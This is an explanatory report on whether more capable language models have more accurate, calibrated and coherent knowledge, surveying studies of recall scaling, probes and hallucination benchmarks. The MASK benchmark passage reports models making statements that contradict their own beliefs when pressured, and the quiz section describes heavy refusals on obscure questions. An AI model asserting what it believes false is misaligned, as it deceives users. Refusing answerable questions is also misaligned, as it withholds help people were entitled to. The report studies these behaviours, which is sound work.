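# Do More Capable AI Models Represent the World More Accurately and Coherently?

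## What it would mean for a more capable model to have a better picture of the world

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Successive models have become far better at exams, programming and scientific problems. To find out whether they also represent the world more accurately and coherently, researchers have quizzed models on facts, compared their answers with one another, scored their forecasts and examined their internal workings. The results are mixed, partly because "a better picture of the world" and "more capable" each have several meanings.

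### What a language model is

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, ideally giving most of the probability to "Paris". To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

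A neural network computes the probabilities. It consists of layers of simple units, with numerical connection strengths between them. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Small research models have under a billion, while the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion.

Developers set a model's parameters through training. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve poor predictions. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents well but converses poorly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training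 takes. When developers publish no figure, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, estimate it as six times the number of training tokens times the number of parameters. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers people. Developers train it further on example dialogues and reward some answers over others, either because human raters preferred them or because a program can check that they are right, as in mathematics and code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use extra computation to write out intermediate steps before they answer, rather than from larger models alone. This report therefore uses "scale" to mean parameters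 or training compute and "capability" to mean how well a model does across many tasks.

### Four senses of a better picture

The most obvious sense is accuracy, meaning that the model gives more true answers to questions whose answers are known. Calibration means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Coherence means that its answers are consistent with one another, whether or not they are true. If a model's answers include both that the Rhine is longer than the Danube and that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, we can tell that one is wrong without looking up either length. Probabilities can also be inconsistent, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. Finally, the model's internal states, the patterns of activity inside the network as it processes a text, may track the state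 of the world, whatever the model writes.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about the lengths of 50 pairs of rivers. Each pair comes up twice, once as "Is the first longer than the second?" and once the other way round. Each model also states its confidence, which is the same for every answer.

| Model | Correct answers out of 100 | Confidence it states | Pairs of answers that fit together, out of 50 |
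|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% | 30 |
| B | 80 | 99% | 30 |
| C | 60 | 60% | 50 |

Model B is more accurate than A but much worse calibrated, since it reports near-certainty and is wrong one time in five. It contradicts itself as often as A does. Model C never contradicts itself, but it has no more right answers than A because it gets 20 of the 50 comparisons backwards in both wordings. The table doesn't cover the models' internal states. Model A's activity might contain a quantity that rises with each river's true length but that its later layers use poorly.

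Real tests can also easily miss that a coherent model is inaccurate. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) posed 16 prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief from the answers to some prompts and checked whether it predicted the answers to the rest. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a ranking scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. This is decent evidence that coherence grows with capability in these three settings, but a model with a consistent and mistaken opinion about every patient would pass the same test.

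### Why accuracy might or might not follow

One reason to expect more capable models to have a better picture of the world is that people write about the world they live in, so the regularities of text are largely regularities of that world. Suppose a model has to predict the figures and comparisons in thousands of travel guides, school essays and shipping reports that mention rivers. It could store every phrase separately, but that uses many parameters and fails on new sentences. Storing each river's length once and deriving the phrases from it takes fewer parameters and also works on sentences outside the training text. Training favours whatever predicts best, so more parameters and more text ought to push a model toward storing the lengths. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a strong version of this argument to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, saying that a model that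 is really good at prediction must have grasped the "underlying reality" from which the text came.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives more concrete examples. Correctly continuing a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution requires understanding multi-digit multiplication. Continuing a wide variety of chess games requires knowing the rules of chess.

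These examples show that some knowledge of the world improves prediction. But worked sums and recorded chess games are favorable cases, because the text is nearly always right. Much other text contains errors, fiction and opinion, and a good predictor has to reproduce those too. After the opening of a ghost story, for example, it should predict that a ghost is likely to appear. If most people who write about a topic share a misconception, the best prediction repeats it. Researchers call a false statement produced this way an imitative falsehood.

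Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles, each ten propositions long and written by a single author, and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the new articles he sampled from the network, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the authors who believe everything. A simple classifier reading the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. The network had learned to distinguish the kinds of author but not which propositions were true, and predicting that encyclopedia better would not have changed this.

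Marks and colleagues suggest that a base model learns to simulate many characters, some of them fictional or mistaken, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, it makes more sense to test whether the Assistant's beliefs are coherent than to look for one coherent set of beliefs in the whole network. The Assistant could become much more coherent while the network remains able to simulate many other characters.

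Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a more philosophical doubt in *Are language models rational?*. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining something false is not a defect. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are defective when they predict text badly, and their truth matters only as far as it helps prediction. Such a model might learn its data most efficiently through a false picture of the world that is simpler than the real one. They grant that a true picture will probably help more often than not. They also think that fine-tuning can add truth as an aim when human raters reward truthful answers.

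It is unclear how far raters do that. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that people approve of responses that are fluent, confident and agreeable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a simple calculation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to show a similar bias in grading. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so training a model toward high scores teaches it to guess.

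Their analysis of pretraining is more surprising, because it applies even to text that contains no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can't infer a person's birthday from their name or job, so it can learn the date only from text that mentions it, and a fact that appears once is hard to tell apart from a plausible invention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to make up an answer for at least 20% of the birthdays. This bound depends on how often facts recur in the data, which adding parameters alone doesn't change.

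The two sides are less opposed than they look. To continue both a hydrology textbook and a confused forum post well, a model needs to represent the river's real length and the popular mistake about it. The argument from prediction is therefore probably strongest when applied to a model's internal states, and to facts that text repeats often or that follow a pattern. It is a much weaker guide to which length the model gives when asked, which depends on the prompt and post-training.

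### What counts as more capable

Testing whether more capable models represent the world better requires first ranking the models by capability. Parameter count is a simple measure where developers disclose it. Training compute also reflects how much text a model processed, but commenters on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* noted that figures are scarce for models with private weights, especially recent ones. Both measures miss post-training and computation at the time of use, which have produced much of the recent progress. Release date is nearly always public, and it combines everything that changed from one year to the next.

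The remaining option is an index built from benchmark scores, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is the one that many recent studies use. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it works. They give each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and suppose that

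score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above should score about 73%, and a model two units above about 88%. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all known scores, 1,324 of them in the original paper, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can share a scale without ever having sat the same test, so long as other models link their tests together. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

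Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's abilities, but on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curve still accounts for about 81% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation depends on who built the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a weaker second pattern in the data, with several of Anthropic's Claude models at one end and OpenAI's models at the other. Models at the Claude end are better at acting as agents, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general capability would suggest. Developers can also tune a model to popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do this more aggressively.

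Using the index here is also somewhat circular. Its benchmarks include exams in academic subjects, so a finding that high-index models answer more factual questions correctly is partly true by construction. This is less of a problem for calibration and coherence, since ordinary benchmarks hardly reward them directly.

Whichever measure a study uses, a comparison across developers mixes the effect of size with other differences. One company's larger model may also have newer text, a different design and a different style of post-training, so its extra size may have nothing to do with it giving more true answers. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested forecasts of trends that grow quickly and then break. They make the same point about the index, which rises together with release date and each provider's training habits. They partly addressed this by running Llama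 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each as a base model and after post-training, on the same series. With developer and generation fixed, comparing the two sizes shows the effect of scale, and comparing the base and post-trained versions shows the effect of post-training. Both mattered, but four models from one company are a thin basis for claims about models in general.

### Rank correlation and the Brier score

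Studies that compare many models usually report a Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on how similarly two measures rank the models. A value of +1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean no consistent relation. Suppose five models have index values of 120, 130, 135, 145 and 150 and answer 40%, 55%, 50%, 70% and 90% of some questions correctly. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the index and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on the questions. The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. For *n* models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

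Rank correlations suit benchmark data because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%, so the relationships between them are rarely linear. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A separate capability scale in *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, has a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's index across 74 models, so the ordering of models does not depend on one group's choices.

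The correlation doesn't measure how much the scores differ. If the five models above had scored 40%, 42%, 41%, 43% and 44%, it would still be 0.9. It also depends on the range of models. Almost any test will put a 2019 model below a 2025 one, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations for that reason. The correlation is also imprecise when there are few models. For example, Merrill and colleagues report a correlation of −0.42 from 28 models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

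The Brier score measures how accurate stated probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a chance of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20% on four days, and it rains on only the first two. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, so the score is 0.125. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.

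The Brier score combines two of the senses of a better picture. If events of some kind happen with frequency *q* and a model always gives them probability *p*, its average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term penalizes poor calibration and is zero when *p* equals *q*, so a model scores best by stating the true frequency. The second term shrinks as the model's answers become more reliably right (or reliably wrong). For the three river models, let the event be that the model's own answer is correct. Models A and C score 0.24. Model B scores about 0.196, which is better, even though its confidence is far from its actual accuracy. If B had said 80% each time, it would have scored 0.16. A model's Brier score can therefore improve because it knows more, even if its calibration does not improve.

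### What a model represents and what it says

All the measures so far apply to a model's answers, and an experiment by Villuri and colleagues shows why that may not be enough. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and half had one altered detail that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity, and tested it on logical structures it had not been trained on. The probe would rate a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time.

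Villuri and colleagues attribute the model's wrong answers to a badly placed cut-off between YES and NO rather than to knowledge the model concealed. Before a model emits a word, it computes a score for each candidate. This model scored YES above NO in every case, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid, so the gap between the two scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. Moving the cut-off, a single number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the largest version they tested, with 8 billion parameters, the probe improved on the output scores by less than one percentage point. When it could reply freely, that version was less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter version, 84.8% against 93.2%, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the models had to choose between the two words, the larger one was more accurate.

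That is a reason for caution about more dramatic reports of a gap. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose internal activity separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with a score of 98.2%, while its written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The 98.2% measures how well the internal activity ranks cases, and the 45.1% is a detection rate at whatever cut-off the model's replies imply, so the cut-off may explain some of the difference here too.

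A model can also say different things in different contexts. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about a fact several times in neutral terms and counted a consistent reply as the model's belief. They then pressured the model to say something else, for instance in a press statement for a client. They measured accuracy by whether the belief matched the fact, and honesty by whether the statement matched the belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. However, by their definition, a model with no consistent belief about a question cannot lie about it, so small models may appear more honest partly because they have fewer beliefs to contradict.

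## Measuring how many facts a model can recall

The most direct test of a model's accuracy is a closed-book quiz, in which researchers ask questions with short, checkable answers and give the model no documents or search engine, so it has to answer from its own parameters. The score depends heavily on the questions, since almost any model can name the capital of Portugal but almost none can name the field of a computer scientist with twenty citations. Researchers therefore sort the questions by how rarely the facts appear in text and look at how far a model gets into the long tail, the very many facts that each appear only a few times.

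### Counting mentions in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, sorted questions by searching the models' training text for related documents. They used two families of models whose training text is public, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a program counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is crude. When the researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions, only a third contained the answer, and another 27% contained something relevant. Each model saw four sample questions with answers before the real question, and a reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer.

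The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents in its training data matched the question, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. Human annotators who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matches, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the text. Accuracy on those questions dropped sharply for common facts but hardly changed for rare ones, because the first model already got most of those wrong. This is good evidence that repeating a fact in the training data makes a model more likely to recall it.

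On questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. The line's R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was 0.98. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match the human annotators on these questions. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, and the annotators had the text in front of them, so the estimate is best taken to mean only that BLOOM was very far from matching them. The log-linear trend has held up much better than this estimate.

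### Seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) extended the test to current models with 1,400 questions, which it calls probes. They are divided into seven tiers of 200, running from common knowledge to near-total obscurity. GPT-5 wrote about 400 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 draw on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and many of those ask when a university, bridge or sports club was founded or built. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, so that a lucky guess at the field earns only half a point.

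Li assigned the tiers using six existing models, ranked from lowest to highest. The first five have 0.5 billion, 7.6 billion, 32 billion, 235 billion and about a trillion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six answers correctly. A model's score is the average of its scores on the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

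Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 points to the average score, and a straight-line fit against the logarithm of size had an R² of 0.91. Each of the seven tiers follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply at a different size, and the average of these curves is close to a straight line. Tier 4 scores climb by about 30 points per tenfold increase, while tier 7 scores climb by 2 and tier 1 scores by only 7, because even small models get most of tier 1 right.

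Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parallel blocks. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, but about 49 billion are active for any one token. Among 41 such models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in Li's scores, and active parameters for 41%. Li found no clear evidence that newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at fixed size rose by an estimated 0.13 points a month, but the 95% confidence interval, −0.04 to 0.33, includes zero.

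The first version of this work, from April 2026, had serious faults. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, produced it in about four days with AI agents, and it drew attention for estimating from recall that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that although the first version subtracted points for wrong answers, its code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the text. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or as having wrong answers in the answer key. After they fixed both problems, the same method gave an estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

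Li accepted the criticism, dropped the penalty and removed 89 doubtful questions. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, so recall is a poor way to measure the size of any single model. The general relationship between size and recall held up much better. Sturgeon and Chan found that recall rose about 15 points with each tenfold increase in parameters in every reasonable subset of models, and they found no time trend after controlling for developer and model family. They agree that total parameters predict recall better than active ones, but they think the contrast in R² overstates the difference because most active counts fall in a narrow range between 10 and 40 billion.

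### Why recall follows the logarithm of size

A fact that follows no pattern takes a minimum number of bits (binary digits) to store, however well designed the network is. A birth date that could be any of 67,200 dates takes about 16 bits, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured how many bits a parameter can hold. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and trained models from scratch on the resulting biographies. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their design. At that rate, the five facts about one person, which total about 47 bits, take up roughly 23 parameters. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

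Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings. No part of a random string predicts the rest, so a model can beat chance only by memorizing. They estimated that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The commonly cited range of 2 to 4 bits combines this estimate with the previous one, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels. At any of these rates, a model can store only a small fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one part in two thousand. They found that once a dataset exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorizes less of each passage and learns reusable patterns instead. Patterns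 can replace memorization for grammar and arithmetic, but not for birth dates.

The storage argument also explains the result for mixtures of experts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that splitting a model into 32 experts reduced its capacity by a factor of just 1.3, even though each token used only 8.8% of the parameters. Facts can be stored in any expert, including those that a given token doesn't use.

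The logarithm looks odd at first, since ten times the parameters should hold about ten times the facts. It comes from how unevenly people mention facts. Suppose there are a million facts and their frequencies follow a simple power law, so that the second most common fact appears half as often as the first and the hundredth appears a hundredth as often. A model that stores the 1,000 most common facts then covers 52% of all mentions. One that stores 10,000 covers 68%, and one that stores 100,000 covers 84%. Each tenfold increase in storage adds the same 16 points. (The match with Li's 15.9 is a coincidence. With a billion facts the step would be 11 points.)

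Scores will therefore rise in a straight line against the logarithm of model size if a quiz draws facts in proportion to how often people mention them, or if, like Li's, it gives equal weight to each band of rarity. On a quiz that drew evenly from all million facts, the three models would score 0.1%, 1% and 10%, in proportion to their size, so the logarithmic pattern comes partly from how the quiz selects facts. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li note that a Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 48.9% on a world-knowledge benchmark and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 63.6%, but that this doesn't imply the larger model stores only 30% more knowledge.

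### Size and topic in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested recall of scholarly references and combined model size and rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, which has 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex index, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. An automated service looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the record. The researchers multiplied the result by a relevance score to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Because Smith co-founded the service, his co-authors checked it against human readers. In 301 ratings, it accepted no invented references as real and failed to confirm 17 real ones.

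For 16 models from four families, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the bottom of the curve, models produce templates. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Further up, models often name a real paper but get the year or a co-author wrong. At the top, nearly everything is right and extra size adds little.

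Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation, and topic frequency adds another 18%. Much of the rest seems to come from training. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05. At 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 scored 0.45 and the older Llama 3.1 scored 0.61.

Smith and colleagues explain the formula as a ratio of signal to noise. A network has to represent more facts than it has dimensions, so the patterns for different facts overlap and interfere with each other when the model recalls one. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000, so a larger model has less noise. Repeating a fact in training strengthens its signal, and the model recalls the fact when the signal exceeds the noise. Log size and log frequency add up in the formula because the logarithm of a ratio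 is a difference of two logarithms. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit this explanation without ruling out others. It correctly predicts that larger models should recall less famous papers. The median citation count of the real papers that Llama 3.1 named was 2,419 with 8 billion parameters and 806 with 405 billion.

On the steep middle part of the curve, quality rises almost linearly with the logarithms of model size and of the number of works on a topic. In the Llama family, ten times the parameters add 0.224 to quality. Across the four families, ten times the literature adds 0.080. Making a Llama model ten times larger therefore improves quality about as much as having 630 times as many works (0.224 / 0.080 = 2.8, and 10²·⁸ ≈ 630). Microfinance loan repayment has 1,341 works in the index and economics has 767,282, about 570 times as many. So a Llama model should do roughly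 as well on microfinance loan repayment as one a tenth its size does on economics.

This is only illustrative, because it divides a slope from one family by a slope from all four. The coefficients of the joint formula, 1.48 and 0.46, give 3.2 steps instead, or about 1,650 times the literature. Either way, size is a powerful substitute for repetition, yet the far end of the tail stays expensive. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. (Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion.)

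### Skill can grow without size

Developers have learned to get much more skill out of the same number of parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast this is improving. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference series of models would need to match its score, divided by the number it has. A model with 2.4 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 7 billion has a density of about 2.9. Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University, where half of the team works, credits better architectures, training algorithms and data processing. The five benchmarks used cover academic exam questions, logic puzzles, mathematics and programming, and none targets rare facts. Sturgeon and Chan doubt the exact rate, partly because the reference models were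 so small (the largest had 0.8 billion parameters).

If recall had improved as quickly, Li's scores for models of the same size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month, ten times the increase Li found. Li ran the same calculation on other benchmarks, using scores developers published for open models.

| Test | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Li's 1,400 questions | 100 | 0.13 |
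| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions in academic subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |

For models of a fixed size, scores on the two tests of plain recall have barely changed, while scores on graduate-level science rose about 24 points a year. The flat SimpleQA trend is based on only ten models, but it is useful support because Li didn't write the questions. Extra reasoning at the time of use is a large source of recent gains in capability, but it also does little for recall. In 30 comparisons of a model with and without it, Li found an average gain of 2.3 points, and none on the most obscure tier. Writing out intermediate steps can only help a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

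So a more capable model need not recall more facts. Over a wide range of models, though, recall and capability will usually rise together, because developers also keep building larger models. GPT-5 scored 75.8% on Li's quiz and versions 5.1 to 5.4 scored between 68% and 72%, but GPT-5.5 then reached 82.6%. Li attributes that jump to an increase in size, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The link is weakest between models of similar size, where an index score is most likely to mislead someone who wants to know how much a model has stored.

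Li makes the stronger claim that factual knowledge cannot be compressed the way skill can. That is true of random facts at the storage limit, but ordinary models may be well below that limit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of worthless text with one part of useful text, and showed each useful fact 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start cut the loss to a factor of 2. Developers who clean or label their data better could probably raise recall without adding parameters, and the gap between Llama and Qwen at 8 billion parameters suggests there is room for this. The flat trend shows only that open models as a group have not improved in this way.

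### How the quiz can mislead

Li's choice of questions partly determines the result. Li discarded about 15% of the candidates because a larger model on the ladder failed where a smaller one succeeded, reasoning that such questions are usually ambiguous. Some may have been facts that the smaller model knew better. Selecting questions this way also guarantees that scores rise with size among the models on the ladder. The model with half a billion parameters answers only tier 1 and scores one seventh, or 14%. The one with a trillion answers tiers 1 to 5 and scores 71%. That is a gain of 57 points over 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 15.9 of the published fit. A different choice of models for the ladder would have given a different slope.

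Li checked that the fit still works when each model is left out in turn, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the ladder had already determined the questions. But nothing in the design forces the 88 open models outside the ladder to fall near the same line. Kandpal and colleagues also found the same shape, and they didn't filter questions by model size. The logarithmic pattern is therefore solid, but the exact slope is less reliable.

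Refusals cause a larger distortion at the frontier. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's quiz, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Since a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, the fall may reflect caution rather than lost knowledge, but we can't tell from these scores how much Sonnet 4 would have got right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a public edition of the test, also counts refusals as wrong. Separating ignorance from caution requires another measure, such as the hallucination rate, which is how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined.

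A quiz also stops measuring recall once its questions enter the training text. Li advises keeping the questions private but has released them, and the Stanford edition publishes responses to each question, so future models could score well by having trained on the answers. Li's program can fix this by drawing a fresh set of questions from the same databases in a few hours. Wrong or disputable answer keys are harder to eliminate, because databases record the most obscure facts least reliably. One question is when Oxford was founded, and Sturgeon and Chan point out that teaching there goes back to at least 1096, while the royal charter dates from 1248.

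The facts these studies test may not represent facts in general. Smith and colleagues tested only English-language references, which probably appear in training text more than most facts do. Li's harder tiers rely heavily on founding years and computer scientists, and whether a model recognizes a scientist depends on more than the scientist's work. With citations held equal, models recognized researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names (22.6% against 44.6%). A model that is familiar with a thing may also not know its details. For well-known entities, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year 47% of the time, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't mention when it opened. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies are random, whereas real facts can often be partly guessed from other facts, so a model that reasons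 well may answer some questions about real facts without having stored the answers.

### Whether looking things up removes the limit

Most of this matters less if the model can search. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage that contained each answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. Models given three paragraphs by an ordinary search program also did better than models answering from memory, at every level of rarity. The search program did slightly worse on rare facts, so those remain somewhat harder even with search. But models of a fixed size have been improving quickly at skills such as finding a date in a paragraph. For someone who wants a museum's founding year, a small model with a good search tool is probably a better choice than a huge model without one.

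Search improves the system's answers without changing which facts the model itself can recall. Recall still matters when nothing prompts a search. A model summarizing a report may miss a false date because it doesn't recall the correct one and so has no reason to check. It can easily look up a rare disease by name, but searching for a list of symptoms may never turn up the disease.

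## Testing whether a model knows what it does not know

Gaps in recall do less harm if a model can recognize them, because it can then run a search or admit that it doesn't know. Some tests let a model decline questions and check whether it declines the ones it would otherwise get wrong. Others ask it for the probability that each answer is correct and compare these probabilities with how often the answers are correct.

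### Declining to answer

AA-Omniscience, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a closed-book quiz that subtracts points for wrong answers. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it would have to check a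 table, the question counts as not attempted.

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the shares of questions that receive these four grades, in that order. The headline figures are then

accuracy = *c*,

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

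At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions it did not answer correctly, was therefore about 69%. The rest of its failures were partial answers or admissions of ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy was about 59% and it answered fewer than 5% of the questions wrongly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which puts its accuracy below 50%.

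Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon per 100 questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns one point, the two models score the same when a wrong answer loses about half a point (9.4/17.5). A user who can quickly check an answer might reasonably prefer Fable, but someone who will act on it unchecked should prefer Carbon.

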